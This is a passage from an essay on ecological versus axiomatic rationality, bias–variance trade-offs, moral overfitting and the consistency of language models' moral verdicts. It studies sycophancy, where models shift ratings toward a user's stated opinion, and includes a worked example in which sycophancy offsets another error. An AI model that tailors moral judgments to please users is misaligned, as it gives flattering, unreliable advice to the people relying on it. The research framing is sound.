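Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, offers a more general reason why the rules of coherence might not apply. Leonard Savage, who helped found modern decision theory, developed it for *small worlds*, in which the decision-maker knows every possible state of the world and every consequence of each action in each state. A lottery is a small world, but chess is not, because it has about 10<sup>120</sup> possible games, too many for anyone to examine. Even a picnic is not a small world, because nobody can list everything that might happen. Gigerenzer conjectures that the axioms of rational choice are valid standards only in small worlds. Elsewhere, a heuristic such as take-the-best, which chooses between options using the first good reason that separates them, can predict better than methods that use more information.

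The disease problem is a small world because the experimenters supply all the outcomes and probabilities. The promise case is a large world, since the stranger might be exaggerating, the friend might already have found other help, and the user has probably left out something important. A model that tried to calculate the best action from invented probabilities could easily do worse than one that followed a simple rule.

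However, Gigerenzer's limit applies more clearly to some rules than to others. A decision-maker needs to know the possible outcomes to maximize expected benefit, but not to give the same answer when asked the same question twice. The best argument for letting wording and order affect a verdict is that, in a large world, they may be useful evidence about facts the user has not mentioned. If they carry no such evidence, uncertainty about the world does not justify letting them affect the verdict.

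### When is a bias really adaptive?

Critics can object that almost any bias looks adaptive if its defender can choose the goal afterwards. Polonioli's history of the term "correspondence" gives this objection some support. Hammond used the term to mean accuracy, but later writers added speed, using little information, reproductive fitness and successful dealings with other people, and some extended the relevant goals to group loyalty and accountability. With so many goals to choose from, a defender can call an inaccurate judgment a success because it was quick, or a slow one a success because it pleased the group.

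Gigerenzer makes a similar complaint about the other side. He argues that labels such as "availability", the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, are too vague to predict anything and are used only to explain deviations from the axioms after someone has found them. He proposes stating a heuristic precisely, testing it against rival methods, and judging it by its predictions for new cases. For a model's order effect, researchers would first name the rule the model follows and the users it is supposed to suit, then measure whether the rule gives those users better advice.

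Such tests are straightforward when there is an outcome to predict. In one study, managers predicted that customers who had bought nothing for nine months would never buy again, and later purchases showed that this rule was more accurate than a complex statistical model. But no later event shows in the same way whether someone was right to break a promise.

### The same dispute in ethics

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) applies the heuristics-and-biases approach to morality. He argues that people rely on moral rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes lead to errors, and that we can identify these errors without adopting a contentious moral view. In one example, people chose between a car with a 2% risk of death in a serious accident and a car with a 1% risk plus a 0.01% risk of being killed by the airbag itself. More than two-thirds chose the first car, although it was almost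 twice as dangerous. When the choice was between 2% and 1.01%, with no mention of the airbag, they chose the lower risk. Sunstein suggests that people were applying a rule against rewarding betrayal, which makes sense for a dishonest babysitter but not for an airbag.

This example is persuasive because nearly everyone choosing a car wants to survive, but others are more contentious. Many people would impose the same penalty on a company whether it would respond by making its product safer or by withdrawing the product and leaving only more dangerous ones on sale. Sunstein considers this a likely error because he assumes that consequences matter to some extent, even if rights and other considerations matter too. But someone who accepts that assumption can still believe that a wrongdoer deserves a certain punishment whatever the consequences. To show that they are mistaken, Sunstein would need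 the stronger claim that the consequences in this case outweigh what the company deserves.

Other scholars raised related objections. *Cognitive heuristics and deontological rules* (2005) distinguishes mental shortcuts from moral rules that people maintain deliberately, even if those rules began as automatic reactions. Mikhail (2005), in *Moral heuristics or moral competence?*, objects that Sunstein has a theory of moral errors but not of the underlying ability to judge correctly. Both objections matter for language models. If a model refuses to lie even when lying would help, the refusal alone does not show whether the model is misapplying a shortcut or following a rule its developers chose.

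*Moral Satisficing* (Gigerenzer, 2010) takes the ecological approach, with organ donation as its main example. About 4% of Danes were potential donors, compared with 86% of Swedes, although 69% of Danes and 81% of Swedes said in a survey that they would be willing to donate. Gigerenzer explains the gap by proposing that most people in both countries follow the same rule, "If there is a default, do nothing about it." Danes had to sign up to become donors, while Swedes were donors unless they opted out. In an online experiment with Americans, more than 80% ended up as donors when that was the default, and only half as many when it was not.

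Gigerenzer suggests that such rules help to coordinate groups, which may have been the original function of morality. But groups can coordinate on bad behaviour, and he notes that imitating peers can lead people to give to charity or to discriminate against minorities. Gigerenzer (2008) writes in *Moral intuition = fast and frugal heuristics?* that heuristics "are not normative ideals", and he doesn't claim that a rule is right because it is common or useful. His theory is about how people can reach a moral goal, not which goals they should have.

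Sunstein and Gigerenzer disagree less than their labels suggest. Both accept that useful rules sometimes give bad results. When that happens, Sunstein would have people examine the intuition behind the judgment, while Gigerenzer would often rather change the environment, for example by making organ donation the default.

### What can stand in for the right answer?

The ecological standard depends on being able to tell success from failure, and in ethics people often disagree about what counts as success. Some psychologists hold that correspondence does not apply to preferences, because a preference cannot be true or false. Polonioli replies that preferences can still be better or worse by other measures, such as reproductive fitness. Fitness is a reasonable measure for an evolutionary biologist studying how animals choose mates, but few people would use it to decide whether to break a promise.

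Judgments could instead be assessed by how well they help a group coordinate, but that assumes that what the group is doing is worth doing. Measurable consequences such as lives saved are a standard that is easier to defend, and both Sunstein and Gigerenzer rely on it. This standard assumes that the consequences we can count matter enough to settle the case. That seems safe for airbags but less so for a promise to a friend, where loyalty and trust also matter.

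Another option is to use people's own goals as the standard, as Gigerenzer does when he looks for environments that help people get what they want. This requires goals that are clear, stable and acceptable. The pair of money gambles is an ideal case, since everyone chose the better combination once they could see it. Seeing a moral dilemma clearly may not settle it, because two people can understand a case fully and still disagree.

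The remaining candidate is considered judgment, which could come from a careful panel or from what the philosopher John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. In that method, people adjust their principles and their verdicts on particular cases until they fit together. Casebeer (2005) recommends that Sunstein adopt a background moral theory with stronger support from this method. Singer (2005), by contrast, argues in *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism* that if many moral intuitions come from heuristics, a moral theory should not have to fit them.

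Another problem with reflective equilibrium is that it is itself a search for coherence, so a researcher who used it to test whether coherence improves moral judgment would partly be assuming the answer. A panel avoids some of this problem if its members judge each case on its merits, but people are subject to framing effects too. A panel that saw only the "lives saved" version of the disease problem would mostly choose the safe programme, and its verdict would look like the right answer. Showing members both versions, in different orders, would at least reveal where their judgment is unstable.

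### What each side would expect from removing an inconsistency

Neither camp made predictions about language models, but their views imply different ones. On the heuristics-and-biases view, when changing the order changes the verdict, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, so a model that learns to ignore order should usually judge better. The improvement should be clearest where people who see both versions agree that order was irrelevant, just as everyone agreed about the combined gambles.

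On the ecological view, whether removing an order effect improves a model's judgments depends on how well the order of the reasons indicates their weight. Suppose users put their weightier reason first in 80% of ordinary messages. A model that always goes with the first reason is then right 80% of the time. If training makes it weigh the reasons by their content instead, and it is right 70% of the time, it becomes consistent but gives worse advice. A test on messages with the reasons shuffled would favor the new method, because the old rule would be right only half the time and the new one still 70%. The new method's disadvantage on ordinary messages disappears if it becomes at least 80% accurate, or if the model moves to users who put their weightier reason first no more than 70% of the time.

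Removing one bias can also make judgments less accurate if it was offsetting another. Gigerenzer cites a theorem from economics, the *theory of the second best*, which shows that when one condition for an ideal result cannot be met, meeting more of the others may not bring the result any closer. Suppose the right rating in the promise case is 0.8, but a model is too strict and rates it 0.2 too low. The model is also sycophantic, adding 0.2 for users who want to go and subtracting 0.2 for those who don't, so its ratings are 0.8 and 0.4. If nine in ten users want to go, the average error is 0.04. Training away only the sycophancy makes the ratings consistent, at 0.6 for everyone, but raises the average error to 0.2. If only one in ten users wants to go, the same training lowers the average error from 0.36 to 0.2.

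## Why can a biased judge generalize better than an unbiased one?

In the last example, sycophancy reduced the error because it offset the model's strictness. A bias can also help when there is no other bias to offset, by making a learner less sensitive to chance patterns in its training data. Statisticians can say exactly when this happens, and Gigerenzer uses their account to explain why simple rules of judgment sometimes beat methods that use more information.

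### Splitting a learner's error into three parts

Suppose a model learns from a random sample of human judgments and then rates one case. Let *t* be the true rating and *f* the model's rating. The value of *f* depends on the sample, so let *m* be the average of *f* over all possible samples. The statistical bias is *m* − *t*, and the variance is the average of (*f* − *m*)². We test the model by comparing *f* with one new person's judgment, *y*, which equals *t* plus a random error *e*. This error averages zero and is independent of the training sample.

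The gap between the new judgment and the model's rating has three parts:

*y* − *f* = *e* + (*t* − *m*) + (*m* − *f*)

Squaring both sides gives the square of each part, plus three cross terms:

(*y* − *f*)² = *e*² + (*t* − *m*)² + (*m* − *f*)² + 2*e*(*t* − *m*) + 2*e*(*m* − *f*) + 2(*t* − *m*)(*m* − *f*)

Now take the average over all training samples and all new judgments. The first cross term averages zero because *e* does and *t* − *m* is a fixed number. The last averages zero because *m* is the average of *f*. The middle one averages zero because *e* and *m* − *f* are independent and each averages zero. This leaves:

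expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

The noise, which is the average of *e*², is the same for every learner. An unbiased learner therefore has a higher expected squared error than a biased one if its variance is larger than the biased learner's squared bias and variance combined.

### Two kinds of lie

Suppose a developer wants a model to rate how acceptable two kinds of lie are. In a very large panel of careful people, 60% would accept a lie that spares someone's feelings, and 40% would accept a lie that avoids an awkward argument. We take 0.6 and 0.4 as the true ratings. Each training label is one person's answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The variance of each label is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both kinds of lie.

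One learner rates each kind separately, by averaging the labels for that kind. It has no bias, and with four labels per kind its variance is 0.24/4 = 0.06. Another learner pools all eight labels and gives both kinds the same rating. On average this rating is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.1 for each kind, so the squared bias is 0.01. But the variance is only 0.24/8 = 0.03, and the total of 0.04 is lower than 0.06. (If we score the ratings against one new person's answer, the noise adds 0.24 to both totals.)

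The separate learner does worse because it estimates each rating from only four people. There is an 18% chance that at most one of the four would accept the lie that spares someone's feelings, giving it a rating of 0.25 or lower. With more labels, this sampling error shrinks, but the pooled rule's bias stays the same. The two learners have the same expected squared error when 0.24/*n* = 0.01 + 0.12/*n*, which gives *n* = 12 labels per kind.

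| Labels per kind | Separate ratings | One pooled rating | Halfway between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 0.02 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 | 0.015 |
| 40 | 0.006 | 0.01 + 0.003 = 0.013 | 0.006 |

The last column gives results for a learner that averages each kind's separate rating with the pooled rating. It does at least about as well as the better of the other two learners in every row, and at 12 labels it beats both.

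These results depend on measuring squared error. The pooled rule gives better ratings by that measure, but it gives worse verdicts if the model has to answer yes or no and the right answer is whatever most of the panel would say. It gives both kinds of lie the same answer, so it is always right about one and wrong about the other. The separate learner, with four labels and a coin toss to break ties, is right 65% of the time. Pooling would be more useful for verdicts if most people accepted both kinds of lie, or rejected both.

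### Curves and cues

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) demonstrate the same trade-off with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials, curves that can bend more often as their degree rises, to random samples of 30 observations. Higher-degree polynomials fitted the samples better, but degree-4 polynomials predicted new observations best, and those of much lower or higher degree did worse.

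They then invented a location where the true temperature curve had degree 3, which let them measure bias and variance separately. Curves of degree 1 and 2 were biased because they could not take the right shape. Curves of degree 3 and above were unbiased, but their variance rose with every degree because they also fit the noise. As a result, the biased degree-2 curve predicted better than the unbiased degree-10 one.

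Their main example of a simple rule is *take-the-best*, which judges which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. It uses yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. It ranks the cues by how often each has pointed to the right answer in known pairs where the two cities differ on that cue. For example, if there are ten known pairs in which exactly one city has a team, and that city is larger in nine of them, the cue scores 0.9. To judge a new pair, take-the-best goes down the ranking to the first cue on which the cities differ, chooses the city that cue points to, and ignores the remaining cues.

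Across 20 real data sets, take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per decision, while its competitors used 7.7. The competitors included multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the best weight for each cue, and tallying, which counts the cues on each side and weights them equally. Regression fitted the known data best, but take-the-best predicted new cases most accurately on average, followed by tallying. Gigerenzer and Brighton asked experienced decision theorists to guess the result, and the theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

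Regression may be too easy to beat when data are scarce, so Brighton and Gigerenzer, in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, report tests of take-the-best against stronger learners, including decision trees and a method that copies the answer from the most similar known case. Take-the-best won at all or most sample sizes in four tasks, which covered city populations, house prices, mammal lifespans and island biodiversity.

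The most informative competitor was a "greedy" version of take-the-best that differs only in how it ranks the cues. After choosing the best cue, it rescores the others on the pairs that this cue failed to separate, and repeats this at each step. Rescoring should help, because a cue that mostly repeats an earlier one adds little. But each new score depends on fewer pairs, so chance affects it more. In the city task, this change alone lowered take-the-best's performance to the level of its competitors.

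The simple version does not always predict better than the greedy one. Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments in which the simple version had no bias. The greedy version predicted better in the first, where the cues were uncorrelated and the weaker cues together could never outweigh a stronger one. The simple version predicted better in the second, where every cue was as closely related to the answer as possible. Almost all of the difference in both came from variance. Take-the-best tends to do well when data are few and noisy and the cues overlap. Tallying does well in similar conditions, when even the best weights predict the answer only moderately well, there are ten or fewer examples per cue, and the cues are correlated.

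Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accept these results but dispute the explanation that ignoring information is useful in itself. A Bayesian learner starts with expectations, called a prior, and revises them as data come in. Parpart et al. prove that take-the-best and tallying are equivalent to Bayesian learners whose priors are infinitely strong in certain respects, so no amount of data could revise them. Ordinary regression is at the other extreme, where the prior has no influence. Learners between the two predicted better than either, and the halfway column in the lies example shows the same pattern. *Robust priors for regularized regression* turns this into a practical method by pulling regression weights towards the heuristic's answer, with an adjustable strength.

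On this account, a learner should usually keep all the information but react to it cautiously. This weakens the claim that less information is better but supports the more important claim that some bias can improve predictions.

### Does this defend verdicts that change with wording?

In the lies example, the biased learner is also the more uniform one, because it mistakenly gives the same rating to two kinds of lie that deserve different ratings. The statistical argument favours simple rules, which often make verdicts more consistent, sometimes so much that cases that should be rated differently are rated the same.

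This argument does not, in general, support verdicts that flip with wording. Suppose the two sets of labels are for the same lie in two wordings, with a true rating of 0.6 for both. With four labels per wording, a learner that rates each wording separately still has an error of 0.06. One that pools all eight labels has an error of 0.03, because pooling no longer introduces any bias. Pooling is better here for any number of labels. Treating an irrelevant feature as relevant increases a learner's variance without reducing its bias.

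The argument could still justify keeping a simple rule that happens to produce flips. A model that goes with the first reason has very little to learn, while one that weighs both reasons might need more data than it has. But researchers would have to show this for the particular rule, and the benefit would come from the rule's simplicity, despite the flips.

### Training sets and prompts

The promise example showed that a model can be inconsistent across prompts without any variance over training sets. Such variance can also cause inconsistency, when a model learns an accidental correlation between wording and verdict. The people who labelled the first wording may happen to be more forgiving than those who labelled the second in one sample, and less forgiving in another.

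When the learner rates the two wordings separately from four labels each, the gap between its ratings has a variance of 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12, so a typical gap is about 0.35. The gap averages zero over many training sets, so the learner has no bias towards either wording, but nearly every individual model would be inconsistent. With 40 labels per wording, the typical gap falls to about 0.11.

More data and a stronger preference for rules that ignore wording both reduce this kind of inconsistency. If every sample contains the same pattern, for example because people usually describe lies they disapprove of in harsher words, the gap is a statistical bias, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. Researchers could distinguish the two by training several models on different samples and checking whether the gap always goes the same way. The four models that Tennant and colleagues tested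 all leaned towards the second reason when it came in a separate message. This suggests a shared cause, although the models' training texts probably overlap and so are not independent samples.

### Moral principles as curves

Some philosophers apply the same reasoning to ethics. Hanson's *Why Health Is Not Special* (2002) compares reflective equilibrium to fitting a curve. The data are our intuitions about particular cases, the curve is a set of moral principles, and the distance between them is the error in our intuitions. The best principles combine a good fit with plausibility before we look at the cases, and simpler principles are usually more plausible. The more error we expect in the intuitions, the simpler the principles we should prefer.

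Suppose we intuitively rate the acceptability of the two lies at 0.6 and 0.4. If each rating is typically off by 0.05, the difference of 0.2 is good evidence that the lies need different treatment. If each is typically off by 0.3, a difference of that size would often appear by chance, and one rule for both lies may be the better guess.

Preferring simple rules reduces errors that vary from one intuition to another, but not errors that the intuitions share. If everyone's intuitions are too harsh on lies in the same way, a simple rule that fits them will be too harsh as well. Hanson also looks for signs that a whole set of intuitions is unreliable, such as an origin in historical accident or a hidden bias towards one's own group. He argues that intuitions about health care show both signs, because they evolved from our ancestors' need to show loyalty to allies. He proposes finding principles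 that fit our intuitions on other topics and applying them to health care. The strength of his case depends on his evolutionary account, which is much more speculative than the statistical argument.

In a blog post, *Minimal Morality*, Hanson takes the argument to its limit by asking what to believe if moral intuitions are extremely noisy. He chooses the simplest pattern he can find in them, which is that it is usually fine for people to do what gets them what they want. From this he reaches something close to economic efficiency as a moral standard. One commenter objected that his starting examples, such as picking up a dropped pencil, are not moral cases. This is a serious problem, because a pattern found where nobody's interests conflict is weak evidence about what to do when interests conflict.

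Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, makes a related criticism of how philosophers treat counterexamples. A theory *overfits* when it follows the data so closely that it reproduces their errors. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points can pass through every point, including the wrong ones, and then change drastically when new data arrive. Williamson sees the same pattern in attempts to define knowledge. Philosophers once commonly defined it as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people whose justified beliefs were true only by luck. Others responded with ever longer definitions, and each met new counterexamples. If even one of the accepted verdicts on these cases is wrong, a definition that fits them all must be wrong too. A simpler theory at least makes the mistaken verdict stand out.

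Williamson thinks the original definition already looks overfitted, because it joins conditions that have little to do with each other. He also warns that counting adjustable parameters is only a rough guide to simplicity. A wave whose peaks are close enough together can pass through all sorts of data, yet it has only three parameters, one fewer than a much less flexible cubic curve.

Powers's *Moral Overfitting* extends the worry about overfitting to moral theories. Immanuel Kant, for example, held that we must treat every person as an end and never merely as a means, but also accepted that a husband is superior to his wife. Adding this superiority to the principle makes it fit what people around Kant believed about marriage, but it also makes the theory predict that inequality in income and public life is acceptable. Without the addition, the principle would have conflicted with the common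 view of marriage and given Kant a reason to question that view. But a simple principle can also be sexist, so simplicity would not have been enough to prevent the mistake.

Powers sees a similar risk in the literature on runaway trolleys, where philosophers revise their principles to fit ever stranger cases. In one, turning a trolley away from five people kills one person, whose body then stops a tractor that was also heading for the five. Powers suggests giving priority to cases that a simple description can generate, such as "harming one person to save many", and not revising a principle for every exotic variation. The simplicity of the principle should only break ties, because we can't find out that a moral principle has failed the way a forecaster can by checking a weather model against the weather. Leaving out strange cases could let philosophers dismiss any inconvenient counterexample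 as exotic, and Powers accepts that some exotic cases may turn out to be important.

*Particularists* reject the search for general moral principles. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known of them, argues that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and count against it, or not matter, in another. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but perhaps not if you stole it from a library. If moral facts are like this, a simple rule is false, and the extra clauses that look like overfitting may describe real differences between cases.

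The statistical argument works even if moral facts aren't simple. The two lies differ, yet using one rule for both gives better ratings when there are only four labels. But a particularist may say that a sensitive person sees what matters in a case directly, and so has far better evidence than a handful of noisy labels. Even with noisy labels, judging the two kinds of lie separately gives better ratings once there are more than 12 labels for each kind. Whether to prefer simple rules therefore depends on how complex morality is, how reliable the judgments are and how many we have. A language model may have plenty of text about ordinary lies but very little about an unusual conflict between duties, so the right amount of simplicity could differ from case to case.

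### Very large networks

Large neural networks can have more parameters, or adjustable numbers, than training examples. They can often fit those examples exactly and still predict new cases well, which seems at first to contradict the lesson about polynomials. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern *double descent*. As a model grows, its error on new data falls and then rises, as in the classical picture, but falls again once the model is larger than it needs to be to fit its training data exactly.

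Error on new data peaks near the point where the model can only just fit its training data. At that point there is almost only one way to fit the data, and the model may have to take an extreme shape to reproduce every mistake in the data. A larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and ordinary training methods tend to find a relatively smooth one. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in several kinds of modern networks, most clearly when they deliberately mislabeled some of the training data.

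The formula for expected error still holds, because it is only algebra, but variance doesn't always rise with the number of parameters. Suppose a model rates each lie by adding a number shared by all lies to a number specific to that kind of lie. In the data, two kinds are rated exactly 0.6 and 0.4. A third kind doesn't appear in the data and its specific number is 0, so the model rates it at the shared number. The model could fit the data perfectly with a shared number of 0 and specific numbers of 0.6 and 0.4, and would then rate the third kind 0. It could also fit perfectly with a shared number of 0.33 and specific numbers of 0.27 and 0.07, and would then rate the third kind 0.33. The second solution has the smallest sum of squared parameters of any that fits the data, and in simple models like this the usual training method finds it if all the numbers start at zero. The model therefore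 has an inductive bias towards treating lies alike, even though it has more parameters than data points.

We can't infer from a language model's size that its moral judgments are overfitted, or that it has no useful biases to lose. To find out, we would have to train the model many times on different data and measure how its verdicts change, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

### Measuring bias and variance in current models

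In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use a method that takes less compute and measures something different. They keep one trained model fixed and ask it the same question at least 30 times. Bias is the error in its average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter from one run to the next. In some tests they also vary the worked examples in the prompt. Their main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of total error that comes from variance.

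The share of error that comes from variance can rise while a model improves. If squared bias falls from 0.08 to 0.02 and variance stays at 0.02, total error falls from 0.10 to 0.04, but the share from variance rises from 20% to 50%. The share can also be zero for a very bad model that always gives the same wrong answer. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM, criticized the researchers for using "incoherence" to mean something so different from its ordinary meaning. One of them agreed in the comments that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. Neither term covers order effects, which can be the same in every run.

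The tests used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This is partly because models reason longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer attempts. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests another explanation, that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one. If so, the pattern comes from the questions and does not show that long reasoning makes models erratic.

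Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. This fits the finding that moral verdicts are more often inconsistent when a dilemma is closely balanced, but Hägele and colleagues did not test such dilemmas.

Averaging answers from o4-mini in groups of up to 32 reduced variance in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, but did not change bias. If the promise model's answers scatter around 0.9 for one order of the reasons and 0.4 for the other, averaging 32 runs of each would make both numbers more stable but leave the gap of 0.5. Removing the gap requires averaging over the two orders or changing the model.

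The right remedy depends on where the error comes from. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) describes a way to identify the sources of error when models rate transcripts. Every model rates every transcript on every item with every prompt, and a statistical model then estimates how much of the error comes from the model, the prompt, the item, the transcript and their combinations. If prompts account for a large share, better or more varied prompts could help. Choosing a different model or prompt would not remove errors that all the models share.

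All of these methods can measure variance without a right answer, but to measure bias they need one, or a stand-in such as a panel's verdict. Hägele and colleagues' open-ended safety questions had no set answer, so the researchers could only measure how much the replies differed. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently in almost every run.

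## Are models' moral inconsistencies by-products of useful learning?

An inconsistency that comes from useful learning is worth keeping only if developers can't remove it without losing the benefit. To test this, researchers can compare the effect of removing it with the effect of an equal amount of unrelated training. For example, suppose accuracy on held-out cases (those not used in training) falls from 80% to 74% after an order effect is removed, but only to 79% after the unrelated training. Removing the order effect then accounts for about five points of the drop.

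Models' moral inconsistencies could come from at least five features of how they learn: they imitate people, respond to context, take the user's views into account, have strong priors about which text is likely, and learn from people who disagree.

### Imitating people

Learning to predict human text gives a model its moral concepts, but it can also teach the model human cognitive biases. In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) object to removing these biases wholesale, because many of them help people reach satisfactory decisions. One alternative they discuss is to keep a bias if it works well in practice, but someone must then decide what counts as working well, which is also a difficulty for ecological rationality. They also point out that a model without biases would not be neutral. For example, a self-driving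 car has no neutral option if it must either stay on course and hit three pedestrians or swerve and hit one. Their argument supports examining biases one at a time, but it doesn't show that any particular bias helps.

Models' answers often match human biases. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, using many versions of 220 decision scenarios and collecting over 2.8 million responses. They report answers consistent with the biases in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Larger models tended to give fewer such answers. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases but increased overattribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character when circumstances may explain it better.

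An answer that matches a stereotype isn't always an error, though. In one example, Knipper and colleagues describe an electrician and a therapist, one wearing overalls and the other a shirt and dress pants, and ask which is the therapist. They count choosing the person in dress clothes as biased. But if, say, half of electricians and 5% of therapists wore overalls, and the rest wore dress clothes, the person in dress clothes would be the therapist 95% of the time.

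If imitation were the main cause of models' errors, models should make the same mistakes as people. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models twelve reasoning tasks from psychology, ten times each. The typical human error made up 37% of Claude 2's wrong answers, the highest share for any model, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and none of Llama 2 70B's. Most of the other wrong answers contained illogical reasoning that people don't usually produce. These models are now old, and a weak model may fail before it gets far enough to make the human mistake. The result shows that models' errors have causes besides imitation, but imitation could still explain some biases in stronger models.

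Models can also exaggerate human biases. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, GPT-4o and other models showed a larger bias than human participants when judging competence from faces. Imitation could produce this too, because if 60% of people favour doing nothing in some dilemma, a model that always gives the most common answer will favour doing nothing every time. But the models' face bias was also larger than the participants' on a nine-point rating scale, so a forced choice between two options doesn't fully explain the exaggeration.

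### Omission and the answer "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on moral biases. It compares GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. The models were more altruistic than people in the self-interest problems. In the dilemmas, they had a stronger *omission bias*, a tendency to favour doing nothing.

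In a second study, most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", but the 474 human participants were not. The two biases affect consistency differently. Suppose a user asks "Should I report my colleague?" and later "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" Omission bias favours "no" and then "yes", and both answers mean keeping quiet. A bias towards "no" favours "no" both times, so the advice switches from keeping quiet to reporting. Both biases appeared again in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum and had 491 participants.

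In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. As Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the version tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. If the biases came from imitating human text or human choices, these two versions should have shown them. Cheung and colleagues conclude that chatbot training is the likely cause. However, pretraining doesn't teach a model to answer questions, and a model that answers almost at random will show little bias of any kind.

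Chatbot training might still have produced these biases as a side effect of something useful. When a user proposes something drastic, "no" is often the safe answer, and a model rewarded for caution in training might also say "no" in dilemmas where neither option is the cautious one. Results from later models make this less convincing as a general explanation. In Huang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards the word "no", but Claude Sonnet 5 leaned more strongly towards "yes" than any other model, even though developers presumably trained both to be cautious.

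Other evidence points back to pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, three times on each of two instruction sets. They measured 32 cognitive biases, 30 of them with a benchmark that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models tuned on the same instructions. But the grouping was loose, scoring 0.10 by pretraining and 0.03 by instructions on a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means clearly separate ones.

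The two findings are compatible if pretraining leaves tendencies that become visible only after further training. Itzhak and colleagues compared the pretrained OLMo and T5 with their tuned versions on three biases. The pretrained models scored close to zero, and the tuned versions scored from −0.32 to 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1.

### Learning from context

A model can learn from its prompt without further training. If a message gives three examples of how a hospital handles confidential information, the model can apply the same policy to a fourth case. To do this, it must let details of the prompt change its answer, and order is sometimes a useful detail. Suppose a user writes that a stranger has a broken leg, then writes again that it is only a sprained ankle. The model should go with the second message because it corrects the first. A model that learned to give later messages more weight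 because they can correct earlier ones might also give more weight to the second of two equally good reasons. That would explain why the models in Tennant's test leaned towards the second reason when it came in a separate message, but this explanation is untested.

Researchers know more about a related bias in choices between rewards. In *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, models that learned from past outcomes in the prompt tended to favour options that had paid more than their alternatives, sometimes over options with higher absolute payoffs. For example, suppose option A paid 6 when its alternative paid 4, and option B paid 8 when its alternative paid 10. A model with this bias may choose A because it beat its alternative, even though B pays more. There were preliminary signs of the bias in models without chatbot training, so human feedback is probably not the only cause.

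In earlier work, telling models to estimate expected payoffs before choosing almost eliminated this bias. The models could still learn from the prompt, since they needed the past outcomes to make the estimates. The bias is therefore not a necessary by-product of learning from context.

It is even harder to see how sensitivity to the order of options could be useful. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of items and then swapped the order. The choice depended on the order in 30% of comparisons for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama 3.3 70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. Prompts designed to reduce bias made almost no difference to these choices, but they greatly reduced the effect of order on answers to opinion surveys.

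### Attending to the user's views

A user's opinion can be evidence about facts the user has left out. Suppose the model gives equal probability to the stranger in the promise case having a serious or a minor injury. Suppose also that 80% of users who have seen a serious injury lean towards driving the stranger to hospital, compared with 30% of those who have seen a minor one. The probability of a serious injury is then 73% if the user leans towards going and 22% if the user leans against it, so the model is right to give these two users different advice.

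If the message already describes the injury fully, the user's opinion adds nothing on that point. A model that still shifts towards the opinion may be applying a useful rule where it no longer helps. But sycophancy could also arise because people who compare two answers may prefer the one that agrees with them. Training on their choices would then reward agreement even when the opinion carries no information.

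If sycophancy comes from treating opinions as evidence, the model's ratings should shift less towards the user's opinion as the user provides more facts, and removing the shift should make the model worse at inferring what users haven't said. If sycophancy comes from rewarding agreement, developers should be able to remove it with little loss in performance. Tennant's results fit either explanation. Claude was the only model whose ratings did not shift significantly towards the user's opinion, but it also responded least to relevant new facts. This could be a trade-off, but four models are too few to tell. Experiments that reduce sycophancy through consistency training are a more direct test.

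### Expecting the usual case

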